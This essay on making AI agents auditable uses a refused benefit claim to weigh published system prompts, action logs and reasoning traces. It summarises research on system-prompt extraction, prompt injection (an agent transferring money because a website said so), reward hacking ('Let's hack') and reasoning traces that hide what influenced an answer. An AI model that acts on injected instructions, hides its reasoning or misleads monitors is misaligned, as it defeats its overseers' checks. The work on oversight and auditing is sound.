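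In a stranger case the same week, Willison (2025), in *Grok*, asked the new Grok 4 which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, and it searched X for Elon Musk's posts on the subject before answering. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* reports that nothing in the official system prompt told it to consider Musk's opinions. In a statement Willison quotes, xAI explained that the model reasoned that it had no opinion of its own and, because xAI had made it, looked up what the company or Musk had said. To correct this, xAI added a line to the prompt telling Grok to rely on its "independent analysis".

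So a firm can edit the prompt to fix behaviour that the prompt didn't cause. Open instructions are therefore more useful for changing an agent's behaviour than for explaining it, and a successful edit doesn't show that the old wording caused the problem.

### Can a reader predict behaviour from the text?

Neumann, Sargeant and Singh think that policies built on prompts assume people can infer a firm's intent from the text and accurately predict the model's behaviour from it. They conclude that neither assumption reliably holds and warn of a "false sense of control".

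The second assumption is easier to test. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 scenarios with conflicting instructions, running each scenario five times per configuration. When a user's request conflicted with a rule in the system prompt, the models followed the rule 84.6% of the time on average. When text returned by a tool conflicted with what the user wanted, they kept to the user's task 69.6% of the time. Across both kinds of conflict, the best configuration scored 97.8% and the worst 32.9%. A reader who knows the prompt but not the model therefore knows rather little about which instruction the model will follow.

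Wording mattered too. Making a system rule firmer, partly by telling the model to ignore attempts to override it, raised average compliance from 78.3% to 93.2%. Some rules that look simple on paper were among the weakest: models obeyed a ban on one particular tool 89.5% of the time, but a ban on all tools only 53.2%. (Where nothing conflicted, they passed more than 96% of the tests, so ordinary instructions are a good deal more dependable than these figures might suggest.)

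Agents can face more than two competing instructions. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on tasks with up to 12 levels of priority, stated openly and without any tricks. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7%. The scoring is harsh because one missed instruction fails the whole task. A model that got each of six instructions right 90% of the time would pass only about half. More worrying for this view, notation alone affected the results. On the coding tasks, writing the priorities as scores instead of ranks lowered the pass rates of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by about eight points each. Small changes to the priority scores that kept their order changed between 4% and 17% of the outcomes, depending on the model, though some of that may be ordinary variation between runs.

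Early results suggested that phrasing matters a great deal even when instructions don't conflict. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which the best and worst phrasings of the same tasks produced scores 45 points apart for Llama-2-70B-chat, a model from 2023. Part of the effect may have come from the scoring. According to *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026), Hua and colleagues showed in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) that rigid methods of extracting answers can inflate apparent sensitivity to phrasing. For example, if a scoring program accepts only the letter B and the model writes "the second option", the program marks the answer wrong, though a human marker would accept it.

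Recent tests mostly find smaller effects from prompt wording, but the effects haven't vanished. In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026), equivalent paraphrases moved scores by up to 13.3 points, though they mattered less than real changes to the agent's design in all four comparisons. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), after researchers corrected a badly worded line, one model's agreement score rose by 0.038 and another's fell by 0.034, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Rerunning unchanged prompts a month or two later moved scores by as much as 0.043, so the effect of such an edit could easily be mistaken for drift.

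*When Stability Fails* (2026) reports a less reassuring result. It tested models with two prompts for picking 20 genes from the same data, which differed only in whether they stressed statistical significance or effect size. For some models the two lists barely overlapped, even when each prompt produced nearly the same list every time. The change of emphasis may have justified part of the difference. But an integrator who repeatedly tested only one wording would have seen steady results and no sign that a similar wording would produce a very different list.

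Average accuracy can hide this from a buyer. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures an agent's robustness to rewording as its accuracy on paraphrased tasks divided by its accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. If rewording a prompt corrects 50 wrong benefit decisions but makes 50 right ones wrong, accuracy stays the same and the agent scores 1, even though 100 people got a different decision.

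Single sentences still have large effects on newer models. Hagar asked six models from OpenAI and Anthropic about the 2026 US midterm elections, with the same ten search results for each question, and added one sentence of memory hidden from the user. A sentence naming a publisher that the user liked put that publisher among the first three citations 33 to 39 percentage points more often. A sentence about the user's houseplant had no detectable effect. Any sensible reader might have guessed both results. It would have been much harder to guess that calling the user a Republican would shift the citations to the right about three and a half times as far as calling the user a Democrat shifted them to the left. (Hagar suggests that the citations leaned left to begin with, which left less room to move.)

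All this is a strong reason not to use a prompt to predict behaviour, but a much weaker reason to stop people from reading it. Hagar's hidden sentences changed the answers a great deal, and a user who couldn't see them would have had no reason to suspect anything.

### Secrecy and security

Most companies still do not disclose their prompts. *From Bias to Positionality* (2026) cites a finding that most platforms also instruct their models to conceal them, and *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) quotes sample wording from Microsoft in which the model must "respectfully decline" to reveal rules that are "confidential and permanent". Companies give two reasons for this secrecy: trade secrecy, which Cofone and Strandburg would not accept at face value, and security. Someone who knows the exact rules can look for ways around them, and a prompt may contain configuration details or user roles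 that would help an attacker.

The usual reply is that secrecy protects very little. Papers reviewed by Neumann, Sargeant and Singh report consistently high success in extracting system prompts, across methods and models, even where filters were meant to prevent it. A firm probably can't rely on its prompt staying secret, and it shouldn't keep passwords or access details in it anyway.

Disclosure is still needed even if anyone can extract the text, because extraction can be unreliable. Willison first reported that Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version of Grok, appeared to refuse to reveal its prompt. He later added that this might be a display fault, or that the model might be searching the web and finding the ordinary Grok prompt, and that he couldn't tell which. An attacker can work from a rough copy and try again, but an auditor needs the exact text, with its date, from the firm that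 used it.

The security objection is strongest for particular passages, such as the thresholds that trigger a fraud check. That would justify withholding those passages from the public, or showing them only to an inspector, but not hiding the rest. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI takes roughly this approach for the most advanced models, since it expects developers to give the system prompt to evaluation teams. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh object that the code doesn't require a version history, so a disclosed prompt can soon be out of date. Assembled inputs also need restricted access, because they contain people's payslips and addresses. A city could publish its template, but it should show the full input only to the claimant, her adviser and whoever reviews the case.

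### The refused claim

If the claimant had the complete input to the model call that produced the refusal, she could confirm that the agent's instructions that day included "refuse when in doubt". To confirm that this line decided her case, someone would have to rerun the call without it. The input would also show her that the model had conflicting income figures and, if the vendor's tool had returned a date, that the higher figure was old.

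Reading the input can sometimes rule out her address as a cause, though it can't confirm that the address mattered. If the integrator's software had stripped addresses and anything that hinted at them before calling the model, her street could not have influenced that call. This works only if the input she sees is complete, which it would not be if the provider had added a hidden message. Reading the input would not help her tell whether the model update was the cause, because the old and new versions could have received exactly the same words.

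## Second view: every action must be logged

A full action log records the input to each model call, the model's response, the tools the framework then ran, and what those tools returned. Supporters of logging every action argue that people must agree on what happened before they can judge a decision or hold anyone responsible for it.

The framework carries out the agent's actions, so it can log each one as it happens without relying on the model's account. This works for both closed and open models, and an integrator that switches model providers can keep its existing logging. A published prompt is evidence of what a firm wanted its agent to do, whereas a log of the benefit claim would show that the agent looked up one income figure, tried nothing else, and recorded a refusal without involving a caseworker.

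*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) proposes logging, at minimum, every change in the agent's state (such as starting, escalating or finishing), its activity, its decisions and escalations, and every human intervention. The paper illustrates this with an email agent but doesn't test it. In the sample log, the agent drafts an email, the system holds it for approval, and a person sends it back with a new date for the event. If the new date later proved wrong, the log would show that a person had chosen it. Another entry records a model's judgement that the condition for asking a human had been met, along with the model's stated reason, so even an accurate log can include claims that nobody has checked.

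### How a log is built

Many agent logs use OpenTelemetry, an open-source standard for recording what software does, which engineers also use well outside AI. Its basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation. Each span has its own identifier and that of its parent, the larger operation it belongs to, so software can reassemble the spans of a run into a tree. An invented log of the benefit claim might look like this:

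| Span | Parent | Time | Operation | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 14:02:07–14:02:19 | Agent run | Claim form; payslips showing £1,750; outcome "refused" |
| 2 | 1 | 14:02:07–14:02:11 | Model call | Full input; model requested and model reported; output: call "income_check" |
| 3 | 1 | 14:02:11–14:02:12 | Tool call, "income_check" | Claimant's reference number sent; £2,050 returned; no error |
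| 4 | 1 | 14:02:12–14:02:18 | Model call | Earlier input plus £2,050; output: call "record_decision" with "refuse" |
| 5 | 1 | 14:02:18–14:02:19 | Tool call, "record_decision" | Refusal written to the case file; no error |

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI give the fields standard names, so that one firm's tools can read another firm's logs. The fields include the kind of operation, the model requested, the model that responded, the number of tokens (the word fragments that models process) and the name of any tool. In their 2025 versions, the conventions left out the text of prompts and outputs unless developers switched it on. With those defaults, the log above would include the times and names but not the payslips, the £2,050 or nearly anything else the claimant needs.

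An integrator facing a complaint might also be tempted to edit the log. A common protection is to chain the entries together with a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes if a single character does:

fingerprint of span 4 = hash(content of span 4 + fingerprint of span 3)

If somebody later changes £2,050 to £1,950 in span 3, the fingerprints of spans 3, 4 and 5 no longer match. An integrator that controls the whole file could recalculate them all, so the protection works only if someone else, such as the city, receives the last fingerprint soon after each run. Even then, matching fingerprints show only that nobody altered the entries afterwards, not that the entries were true or complete when the framework wrote them.

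### A fuller record

A researcher would want many more than five spans. Hagar ran his experiments on hidden memories with a software package he calls TRACE, which records the system prompt, the complete input before every model call and, separately, the request sent to the provider. It stores tool definitions as well as calls, so a reader of the benefit log would see that the vendor had described its income figures as "verified, up-to-date". TRACE also records when the software selected each memory, how it converted the memory to text, where it inserted that text and whether anything changed it later. It logs file changes, the model name requested and the model name the provider reported.

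TRACE also guards against influences that the log would not record. It starts each run in an empty workspace and stops the framework from loading instruction files and extensions already on the researcher's machine. The agent can't see the logging software. These measures suit an experiment in which the researcher has fixed the questions and search results in advance. A city handling thousands of live claims could log the same fields with some extra storage, but the provider's hidden additions would still be missing.

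### Turning a log into an explanation

Few claimants could read a log like that, so someone has to translate it. The software built by Vineis and colleagues compares what an agent treated as settled with what its log supports. At each step, a language model proposes entries for a report and must point to the exact place in the log that supports each one. Ordinary code discards proposals whose pointers are missing or of the wrong kind, then makes the comparison. A model then writes the explanation in prose and may refer only to items in the checked report.

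They tested this on 548 runs by three agents that answered questions from two benchmarks. For 32 of the runs, a human annotator built a reference report directly from the log. The staged reports got 82% of the reference entries right on average, while the same language model got 6% right when asked to fill in the whole report at once. Part of that gap probably comes from the test itself, because the reference followed the staged method's format, the scoring counted any discrepancy in an entry as an error, and the model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was small.

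The results for prose explanations give reason to worry about sending claimants explanations that a chatbot wrote from a log. When the model wrote explanations directly from the log, human evaluators judged 73% of them reasonably complete but rejected 46% as unfaithful to the log. A second model, used as a grader, didn't reliably detect the problem. It rated 83% of these explanations good overall, while the human evaluators rated 22% good.

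### Finding the fault

An auditor often wants to know where a run went wrong, and finding that point is harder than summarising the run. Researchers study this by giving a model the log of a failed run and asking it to name the step that caused the failure. Models did very poorly at this in 2025 and improved a good deal in 2026.

The best-known test is Who&When, which Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. A model must name the responsible agent and the "decisive" step, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts chose the labels by reading the logs and discussing the hard cases. This took them 84 hours in total, and each was initially unsure about 15% to 30% of the labels. They labelled the runs without rerunning the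 systems, so an answer counts as correct if it matches their opinion of what would have happened.

With GPT-4o, the best method for naming the agent was right 53.5% of the time, averaged over four test settings. The best method for naming the step was right 14.2% of the time on the same average, compared with about 12% for random guessing.

Those logs contained what the agents wrote but not what they had been given to read. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that this makes at least 21% of the Who&When cases impossible to diagnose reliably. They built a benchmark, TraceElephant, from 220 failed runs with complete logs. Their main method found the step that caused the failure 30% of the time with the full information, and 17% of the time without the inputs and the description of the system. This is probably the best evidence that a rule should specify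 what a log contains, because a log without the inputs would still count as a log of every action.

Better methods have also raised scores on the original benchmark. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe one, DuoTrace, in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*. It learns what successful runs look like, then passes the 20% of steps that look most unusual to a language model, along with their immediate context. *FALAT* (2026) searches back through the dependencies between steps. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) simply prompted newer models.

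| Logs | Method | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, all 184 | Best prompting methods with GPT-4o, 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, all 184 | DuoTrace with an existing method called CORRECT, August 2026 | 72.3% | 50.0% |
| Who&When, automatically built systems | *FALAT*, June 2026 | 68.0% | 46.0% |
| | GPT-5.6 Terra, October 2026 | 65.1% | 52.4% |
| Who&When, hand-built system | *FALAT*, June 2026 | 73.0% | 29.1% |
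| | Claude Opus 4.8, October 2026 | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| TraceElephant, all 220 | Full logs | 66% | 30% |
| | Agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |

The October figures are consistent with test sets of about 63 and 28 logs, so a single log from the hand-built system changes its score by nearly four percentage points. Those logs are also much longer, and all come from one product, Magentic-One. However, an auditor may not need an exact match. On those long logs, *FALAT* came within five steps of the label in up to 53% of cases, which would at least show a human reader where to start.

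*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) set models the broader task of finding every error in 148 OpenTelemetry traces and assigning each one a category, such as choosing the wrong tool or misreading its output. Human annotators had labelled 841 errors. The strictest score, as *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) defines it, is the share of a model's reported errors that match a human label in both location and category. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 18% on research questions and 5% on coding tasks. Three of the eight models couldn't process the coding traces, which averaged over 600,000 tokens. These are 2025 models, so the scores are a poor guide to what current ones could do. About 42% of the labelled errors involved formatting or ignored instructions, and a model could miss many of those and still find the error that made the run fail.

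### What a correct label means

A method for finding the step where an agent failed can score well just because of how the failures were labeled. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied customer-service agents for an airline and a retailer in a simulated test. In most failures, the agent gave up while it could still have completed the task. No single step makes such a failure unavoidable, so by convention the label goes on the step where the agent gave up, which is usually the last. On three sets of these runs, always choosing the last step, without reading anything, was right 67% to 96% of the time.

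To find real turning points, the researchers replayed each agent's changes to the database and looked for the first one after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right result. Only 66 of 596 failures had one. On those failures alone, the rule of thumb fell to near chance. The share of failures with a turning point varied by task, from about 2% for the retail agent to 87% for a telecoms agent in a newer version of the test.

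This problem affects Who&When less. Always choosing the first step would be right for only 16% of the logs from automatically built systems, so the 2026 scores of around 50% must reflect some ability to read a log.

The faulty step in the benefit claim would still be hard to label. The old income figure arrives in span 3, but the tool did what its vendor built it to do. In span 4 the model gives that figure more weight than the payslips, and an annotator would probably put the label there. If the agent had a later step for checking refusals, TraceElephant's rules would move the label to that step, because they place the fault where the system could have recovered but didn't. Deleting the line "refuse when in doubt" might be the right repair, but that line isn't a step, so it can't be the answer on a test of which step was faulty.

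### Cause, gaps and privacy

The log records the £2,050 before the refusal, but this order doesn't show that the amount was the reason for it. The five spans would look exactly the same if the model had refused the claimant because of her address. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that even a full log can end up supporting a mistaken account if nobody can reliably tell which step was at fault. It also describes how blame tends to shift towards the step where an error becomes visible, for example when one agent makes a bad plan, a second acts sensibly on it, and a third exposes the defect by running a check. The log does supply the inputs for rerunning the claim with one thing changed, which could show whether the amount or the address led to the refusal.

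Logs also have gaps that are hard to notice from the log alone. If an agent writes a script and runs it, the framework may record one tool call even though the script contacted fifty websites. If a tool returns a figure without a date, the log has no date either. Vineis and colleagues say that their software can explain only behaviour and evidence that the log recorded, and a human auditor has the same limit.

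Closing these gaps makes the log more intrusive. A complete record of the claim contains the claimant's address, wages and household details, perhaps repeated in every model call, and engineers who open it to fix a fault will see them. Naagarajan and Streif point out that monitoring real logs involves people's rights to see and delete their data. The integrator can delete payslips without breaking a tamper-proof chain if it keeps them in a separate store and chains only their fingerprints. Each fingerprint is calculated with a random number added, so that nobody can recover a wage by trying every plausible amount. The integrator deletes the random numbers along with the payslips.

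Removing personal details from the start would protect a claimant's privacy, but if the log left out her address, nobody could use it to test whether her address counted against her. Restricting who can open the full log, and deleting it once the time for appeals has passed, would protect her with less harm to her case.

### Who reads it

If nobody reads a log, it protects no one until something else reveals the problem. TRAIL's annotators needed 30 to 40 minutes per trace. At that rate, a city that refused 1,000 claims a month would need at least 500 hours a month to check them all. Nothing in the benefit log would obviously lead the city to check this claim in particular, because every span ended without an error.

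Software can do some of the log reading, but it raises many false alarms. The detector that Naagarajan and Streif built compares each run with runs known to have succeeded. If 1% of runs fail and the operator accepts false alarms on 10% of the good runs, only about 6% of the flagged runs are real failures. They recommend using the detector to decide which runs people should review first. It works best with the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it runs, which an integrator using a closed model can't normally get. When they asked a language model to judge the runs from the text, it labeled 99% of them failures.

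Naagarajan and Streif warn that an operator could also use a detector like this to find failing runs and quietly drop them. They recommend keeping the alerts in the audit trail so that removing one would show.

A deployer can catch many ordinary faults without reading whole logs by deciding in advance which cases a person should review. The benefit claim needed only a rule that sends a file to a caseworker whenever the payslips and the income tool show different amounts. Simple code could apply that rule to spans 1 and 3 before the refusal went out, as long as the framework had recorded the amounts.

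## Third view: the agent's written reasoning must be kept and open to audit

The log of the benefit claim shows the income tool returning £2,050 in span 3 and the model's refusal request in span 4. It does not record how the model weighed that figure against the payslips. Many current models write out their reasoning at this point, before they choose an action, and supporters of the third view want firms to keep that text and let auditors read it.

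The system prompt records the agent's instructions and the action log records what it did, but only the reasoning trace records, in plain language, what the model considered in between. If a trace contains the line "the tool's figure is verified, so ignore the payslips", a caseworker with no technical training can spot the mistake. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, presents readable reasoning as a way to stop treating advanced AI as a "black box", and warns that technical and commercial pressures could eliminate that readability.

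### Why a model might need the text

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), written by a group that includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, gives the fullest argument for relying on traces, which it calls chains of thought. A model produces each word by passing numbers up through a fixed stack of layers. A result computed near the top can't return to the bottom except as a written word, which the model reads when it produces the next one. A long calculation in which each step needs the previous step's result therefore has to go through the text. On hard enough tasks, the trace is the model's working memory, and because models learn from human writing, people can understand it by default.

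Models also tend to write out their reasoning when the task doesn't require it. Korbak and colleagues cite traces in which a model wrote "Let's hack" before misbehaving, and one in which an agent wrote "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". A deployer would want to catch the second statement before the payment goes out.

Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the argument has limits. If a model needs the text, some of its reasoning must appear there, but other relevant reasoning may not. They also have in mind an automated monitor that reads traces and flags suspicious runs. Such a monitor can be valuable even if it misses a good deal, whereas a claimant wants to know what decided one case. The need for the text may also be shrinking. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) notes that recent frontier models can do more without writing anything down, though its experiments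 suggest that developers can train models to write more informative traces.

### Raw text, summaries and later explanations

As *what is reasoning* explains, the model writes its reasoning in a scratchpad before its final answer. Both are the same kind of text, and markers separate the two so that the software can send the reasoning to a separate stream. Developers typically train reasoning models by rewarding only the final answer, so training doesn't directly push the model to make its reasoning presentable. For that reason, Korbak and colleagues trust these traces more than the reasoning of older models, which was part of an ordinary answer and therefore subject to the same incentive to look helpful.

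People use "the agent's reasoning" for at least three different texts. For the benefit claim they might look like this (all invented):

| Text | Where it comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Raw trace | The model, before it acts | "Payslips 1,750. Tool 2,050, verified. Limit 1,900. These conflict. Could pass to a caseworker, but must record a decision. Refuse when in doubt. So refuse." |
| Provider's summary | The provider, from the raw trace | "Compared the income figures with the limit and decided to refuse." |
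| Explanation on request | The same model or another one, after the decision | "Your household income is above the £1,900 monthly limit." |

The explanation is the most readable of the three, but it leaves out the conflict between the figures, the fact the claimant most needs. Nothing in it is tied to the reasoning that preceded the refusal. Vineis and colleagues check their explanations against the log, but a log can confirm only what the agent did and saw. GSA's March draft called for a summary of intermediate steps but did not specify whether an agency would get a condensed trace or an account that a model composed later.

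### What customers can get

According to OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models, which covers GPT-6.2 Astra, customers can't see the raw reasoning through the API, though they pay for it and can see its length, which ranges from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. With GPT-5.6 models, the server by default carries reasoning from earlier turns into later ones, so reasoning that the integrator never saw can influence a decision several steps later.

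The API leaves out reasoning summaries unless the customer opts in, according to documentation quoted in *Why Does Reasoning Summaries Do This?*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum. Vercel, whose gateway connects software to other companies' models, shows how to request a condensed or detailed summary from GPT-6 Astra. In another forum thread, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, customers complained that summaries they had requested came back empty. OpenAI replied that it had undone the change responsible, and that the fault had been more common in long conversations and when the model called tools before answering, as agents normally do. Some customers replied that they still had the problem.

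*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Google, like OpenAI, show users what appears to be a summary instead of the reasoning trace.

With an open-weight model, whoever runs the model can keep the raw trace. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* describes how to return it from gpt-oss, the company's open-weight model, and adds that OpenAI's hosted models will not offer this "for the time being". DeepSeek's R1 also exposes its raw traces. But most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed used closed models, so many integrators subject to a rule requiring raw traces would never have had access to them.

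Companies have a commercial reason to withhold traces, since a rival could train its own model on the text. Korbak and colleagues give a better reason. If the public can read traces, a company will come under legal and reputational pressure to train the model to write ones that "look safe". That training could change the text without changing the decisions, which would make the traces much weaker evidence. Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation on whether to show traces to users. Audits could create the same problem. If a regulator fined firms for what their traces contained, firms would have a strong incentive to clean up the traces first. An auditor who reads them in confidence and treats a bad passage as a reason to investigate would create less of that pressure, though probably still some.

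Integrators can also lose the record by cutting back on reasoning. OpenAI's customers choose how much effort a model puts into reasoning, and lower settings are faster and use fewer tokens. Some models, though not GPT-6.2 Astra, accept a setting of "none", which the guide suggests for jobs such as classification. An integrator could easily treat sorting claims into "award" and "refuse" as classification, and an agent built that way would leave no written reasoning to audit.

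### Planting a hint

Many researchers assume that a model's written reasoning explains its answer. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) argues against this assumption. It sampled 1,000 recent papers that used chain-of-thought reasoning and estimated that about a quarter treated it as a way to make a model interpretable. Among the 42 medical papers, 16 did.

Researchers can test the assumption by planting an influence and looking for it in the trace. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this with 12 open-weight models and 498 multiple-choice questions:

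1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer, such as a line claiming that a Stanford professor favours C.
3. Keep only the runs in which the model switched to C.
4. Check whether the trace acknowledges the hint.

The result is a faithfulness rate:

faithfulness rate = switched answers whose trace acknowledges the hint ÷ all switched answers

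If a hint changes 50 answers and 20 of the traces acknowledge it, the rate is 40%.

The method goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023), which tested models that predate today's reasoning models. It compared similar prompts that differed in one biasing feature, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The feature changed the models' answers, but their written reasoning didn't mention it. Even *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, an essay critical of how people read this literature, accepts that the experiment ruled out the simple picture in which the question produces the reasoning and the reasoning alone produces the answer.

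Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged 25% of the hints that had influenced it, and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39%. The unfaithful traces were longer than the faithful ones, so a reader couldn't assume that a longer trace was more faithful.

Young found higher rates. Across 10,276 switched answers, the traces acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time according to his main judge, which was itself a language model. A second method, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to a panel of three models, put the figure at 82.6%. A selection of the results:

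| Model | Anthropic's test, 2025 | Young, main judge | Young, second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% | Not tested | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39% | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | Not tested | 89.9% | 97.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Not tested | 84.9% | 94.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Not tested | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | Not tested | 39.7% | 37.1% |

DeepSeek-R1's faithfulness scores ranged from 39% to 95%. Young thinks his hints were more explicit than Anthropic's and his judge more lenient, and the model behind the name may have changed since. A regulator who wrote "at least 80% faithful" into a rule would therefore have to specify the hints and the judge too, or the number would mean very little. Most integrators use closed models that return only summaries of their reasoning. Outsiders can't run the full test on these models, so they depend on what the provider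 publishes.

How often models acknowledged a hint depended heavily on the kind of hint. They acknowledged one framed as a stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, the professor's opinion 53.9%, and a claim that the model had picked the same answer in an earlier conversation 35.5%. Young also cites an experiment with logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Models may well be more likely to write about an influence that looks improper or surprising than about one that looks like ordinary background, such as an address on a claim form.

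One of Young's results strongly supports keeping traces anyway. A rough keyword count found the hint mentioned in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 93% and zero, so an auditor who had only that model's final answers would have found no mention of the hints.

### When the task demands real working

Critics think these experiments set too strict a standard. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a trace that omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, because any short text must leave out most of what a model computes. On questions that took several steps, many of the traces that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness, including more than half of them for some models.

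*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (METR, 2025) took the objection further. METR, which evaluates AI models, noticed that the usual hints are trivial, since a model can use "the answer is C" in a single step without writing anything about it. METR replaced the multiple-choice questions with maths problems that the models couldn't solve or plausibly guess, and wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One clue hid the answer in a software developer's note as a sum that included the length of a Latin phrase. A model that gave the right answer must have used the clue, and with the harder clues it had to work the clue out in writing first.

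In 21,272 runs of that harder sort, the researchers found only three in which a model plausibly hid both the steps and its use of a clue. They also gave another model, o3, the maths problem and the trace without the clue, and asked whether the solver had done the maths. It correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 96.2% of those that didn't. It did nearly as well with trivial clues.

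This is good evidence that a reader can detect some things from a trace that isn't candid. But METR counted a trace as faithful if it either mentioned the clue or showed all the main steps of working it out, so a model that said the numbers came from a dream and then did the sum correctly would count as faithful. The models were still unreliable on the stricter test of admitting they had used the clue, even when the clues were hard. The researchers also wrote a rather unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet mostly ignored them otherwise.

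OpenAI's monitorability evaluation of December 2025 also dropped the demand for a complete account. It measures how well a monitor can predict some chosen fact about what the model did. As *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) describes the tests, some set problems with only a few possible routes to a solution and ask which one the model took, and others look for signs that the model relied on a known property of its output. OpenAI found that longer traces were generally easier to monitor. That would make low reasoning settings a false economy for an integrator who expects an audit. (Young saw no consistent link between length and faithfulness across his 12 models, so the advantage may not hold when comparing one model with another.)

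### An influence that never reaches the page

Unlike METR's clues, many of the facts that could bias a decision about a person don't need working out. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) tested facts of this sort in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, and their experiment is the closest to the benefit claim.

They gave models the records of patients with suspected thyroid disease, each with up to 22 details such as age, sex and blood results, and asked for one of ten diagnoses. Then they deleted the sentence stating the patient's sex and asked again, sampling at least a thousand traces each way for the comparisons they relied on. If the model reaches the right diagnosis more often with the sentence than without it, the difference gives a minimum for how often the patient's sex influenced the right answers:

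minimum share influenced = (success rate with the fact − success rate without it) ÷ success rate with the fact

With success rates of 50% and 40%, for example, the patient's sex must have influenced at least a fifth of the correct diagnoses.

They restricted one analysis to cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without writing a trace first. In those cases the trace can't have been a story made up to fit an answer the model already had. For Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers on average, and a note about the drug thyroxine influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never presented either as a reason. (A trace that merely repeated the patient's sex while listing the details didn't count.)

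Bürger and colleagues tested whether the model reasoned without regard to sex and adjusted its answer only at the end. They took reasoning traces written without the patient's sex, stopped each one where the model had settled on a diagnosis, and only then inserted the patient's sex. This reproduced about 7% of the full effect, so most of the influence must have come through the reasoning, even though the traces didn't state sex as a reason.

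The largest model in their tests had 31 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading closed models, so the percentages may not carry over. A patient's sex can also be a legitimate factor in a diagnosis. And because the method works on many samples, it can't establish whether sex influenced any single answer. Bürger and colleagues expect traces to become reliable when the influence itself requires many consecutive reasoning steps. That fits METR's results, and it leaves auditors better placed to detect elaborate schemes than simple prejudice.

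### What readers do with a trace

Even when a trace contains the right information, the reader still has to understand it. The experiments on this are mostly small, and they don't support the hope that readers will catch errors or the fear that they'll believe anything.

Palod and colleagues gave people eight hard maths and science problems with an AI's answers, half of them wrong. The participants had finished high school but mostly couldn't solve the problems themselves, which is roughly the position of a claimant facing a benefits decision. Each of five groups, with 25 people in each, saw different material:

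| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The answer and the raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| The answer and a summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| The answer and an argument in its favour | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Their figures are more favourable to the raw trace, which helped people accept right answers and neither raised nor lowered how often they accepted wrong ones. Only the two-sided explanation cut the acceptance of wrong answers by much. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a gap of seven points could be chance.

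Participants also rated how well each text helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They found 56.5% of the raw traces helpful, the lowest score, and 83% of the one-sided arguments, the highest. A different model had written those arguments after the AI answered. Given these ratings, a claimant who could choose would probably pick the text least connected to how her claim was decided.

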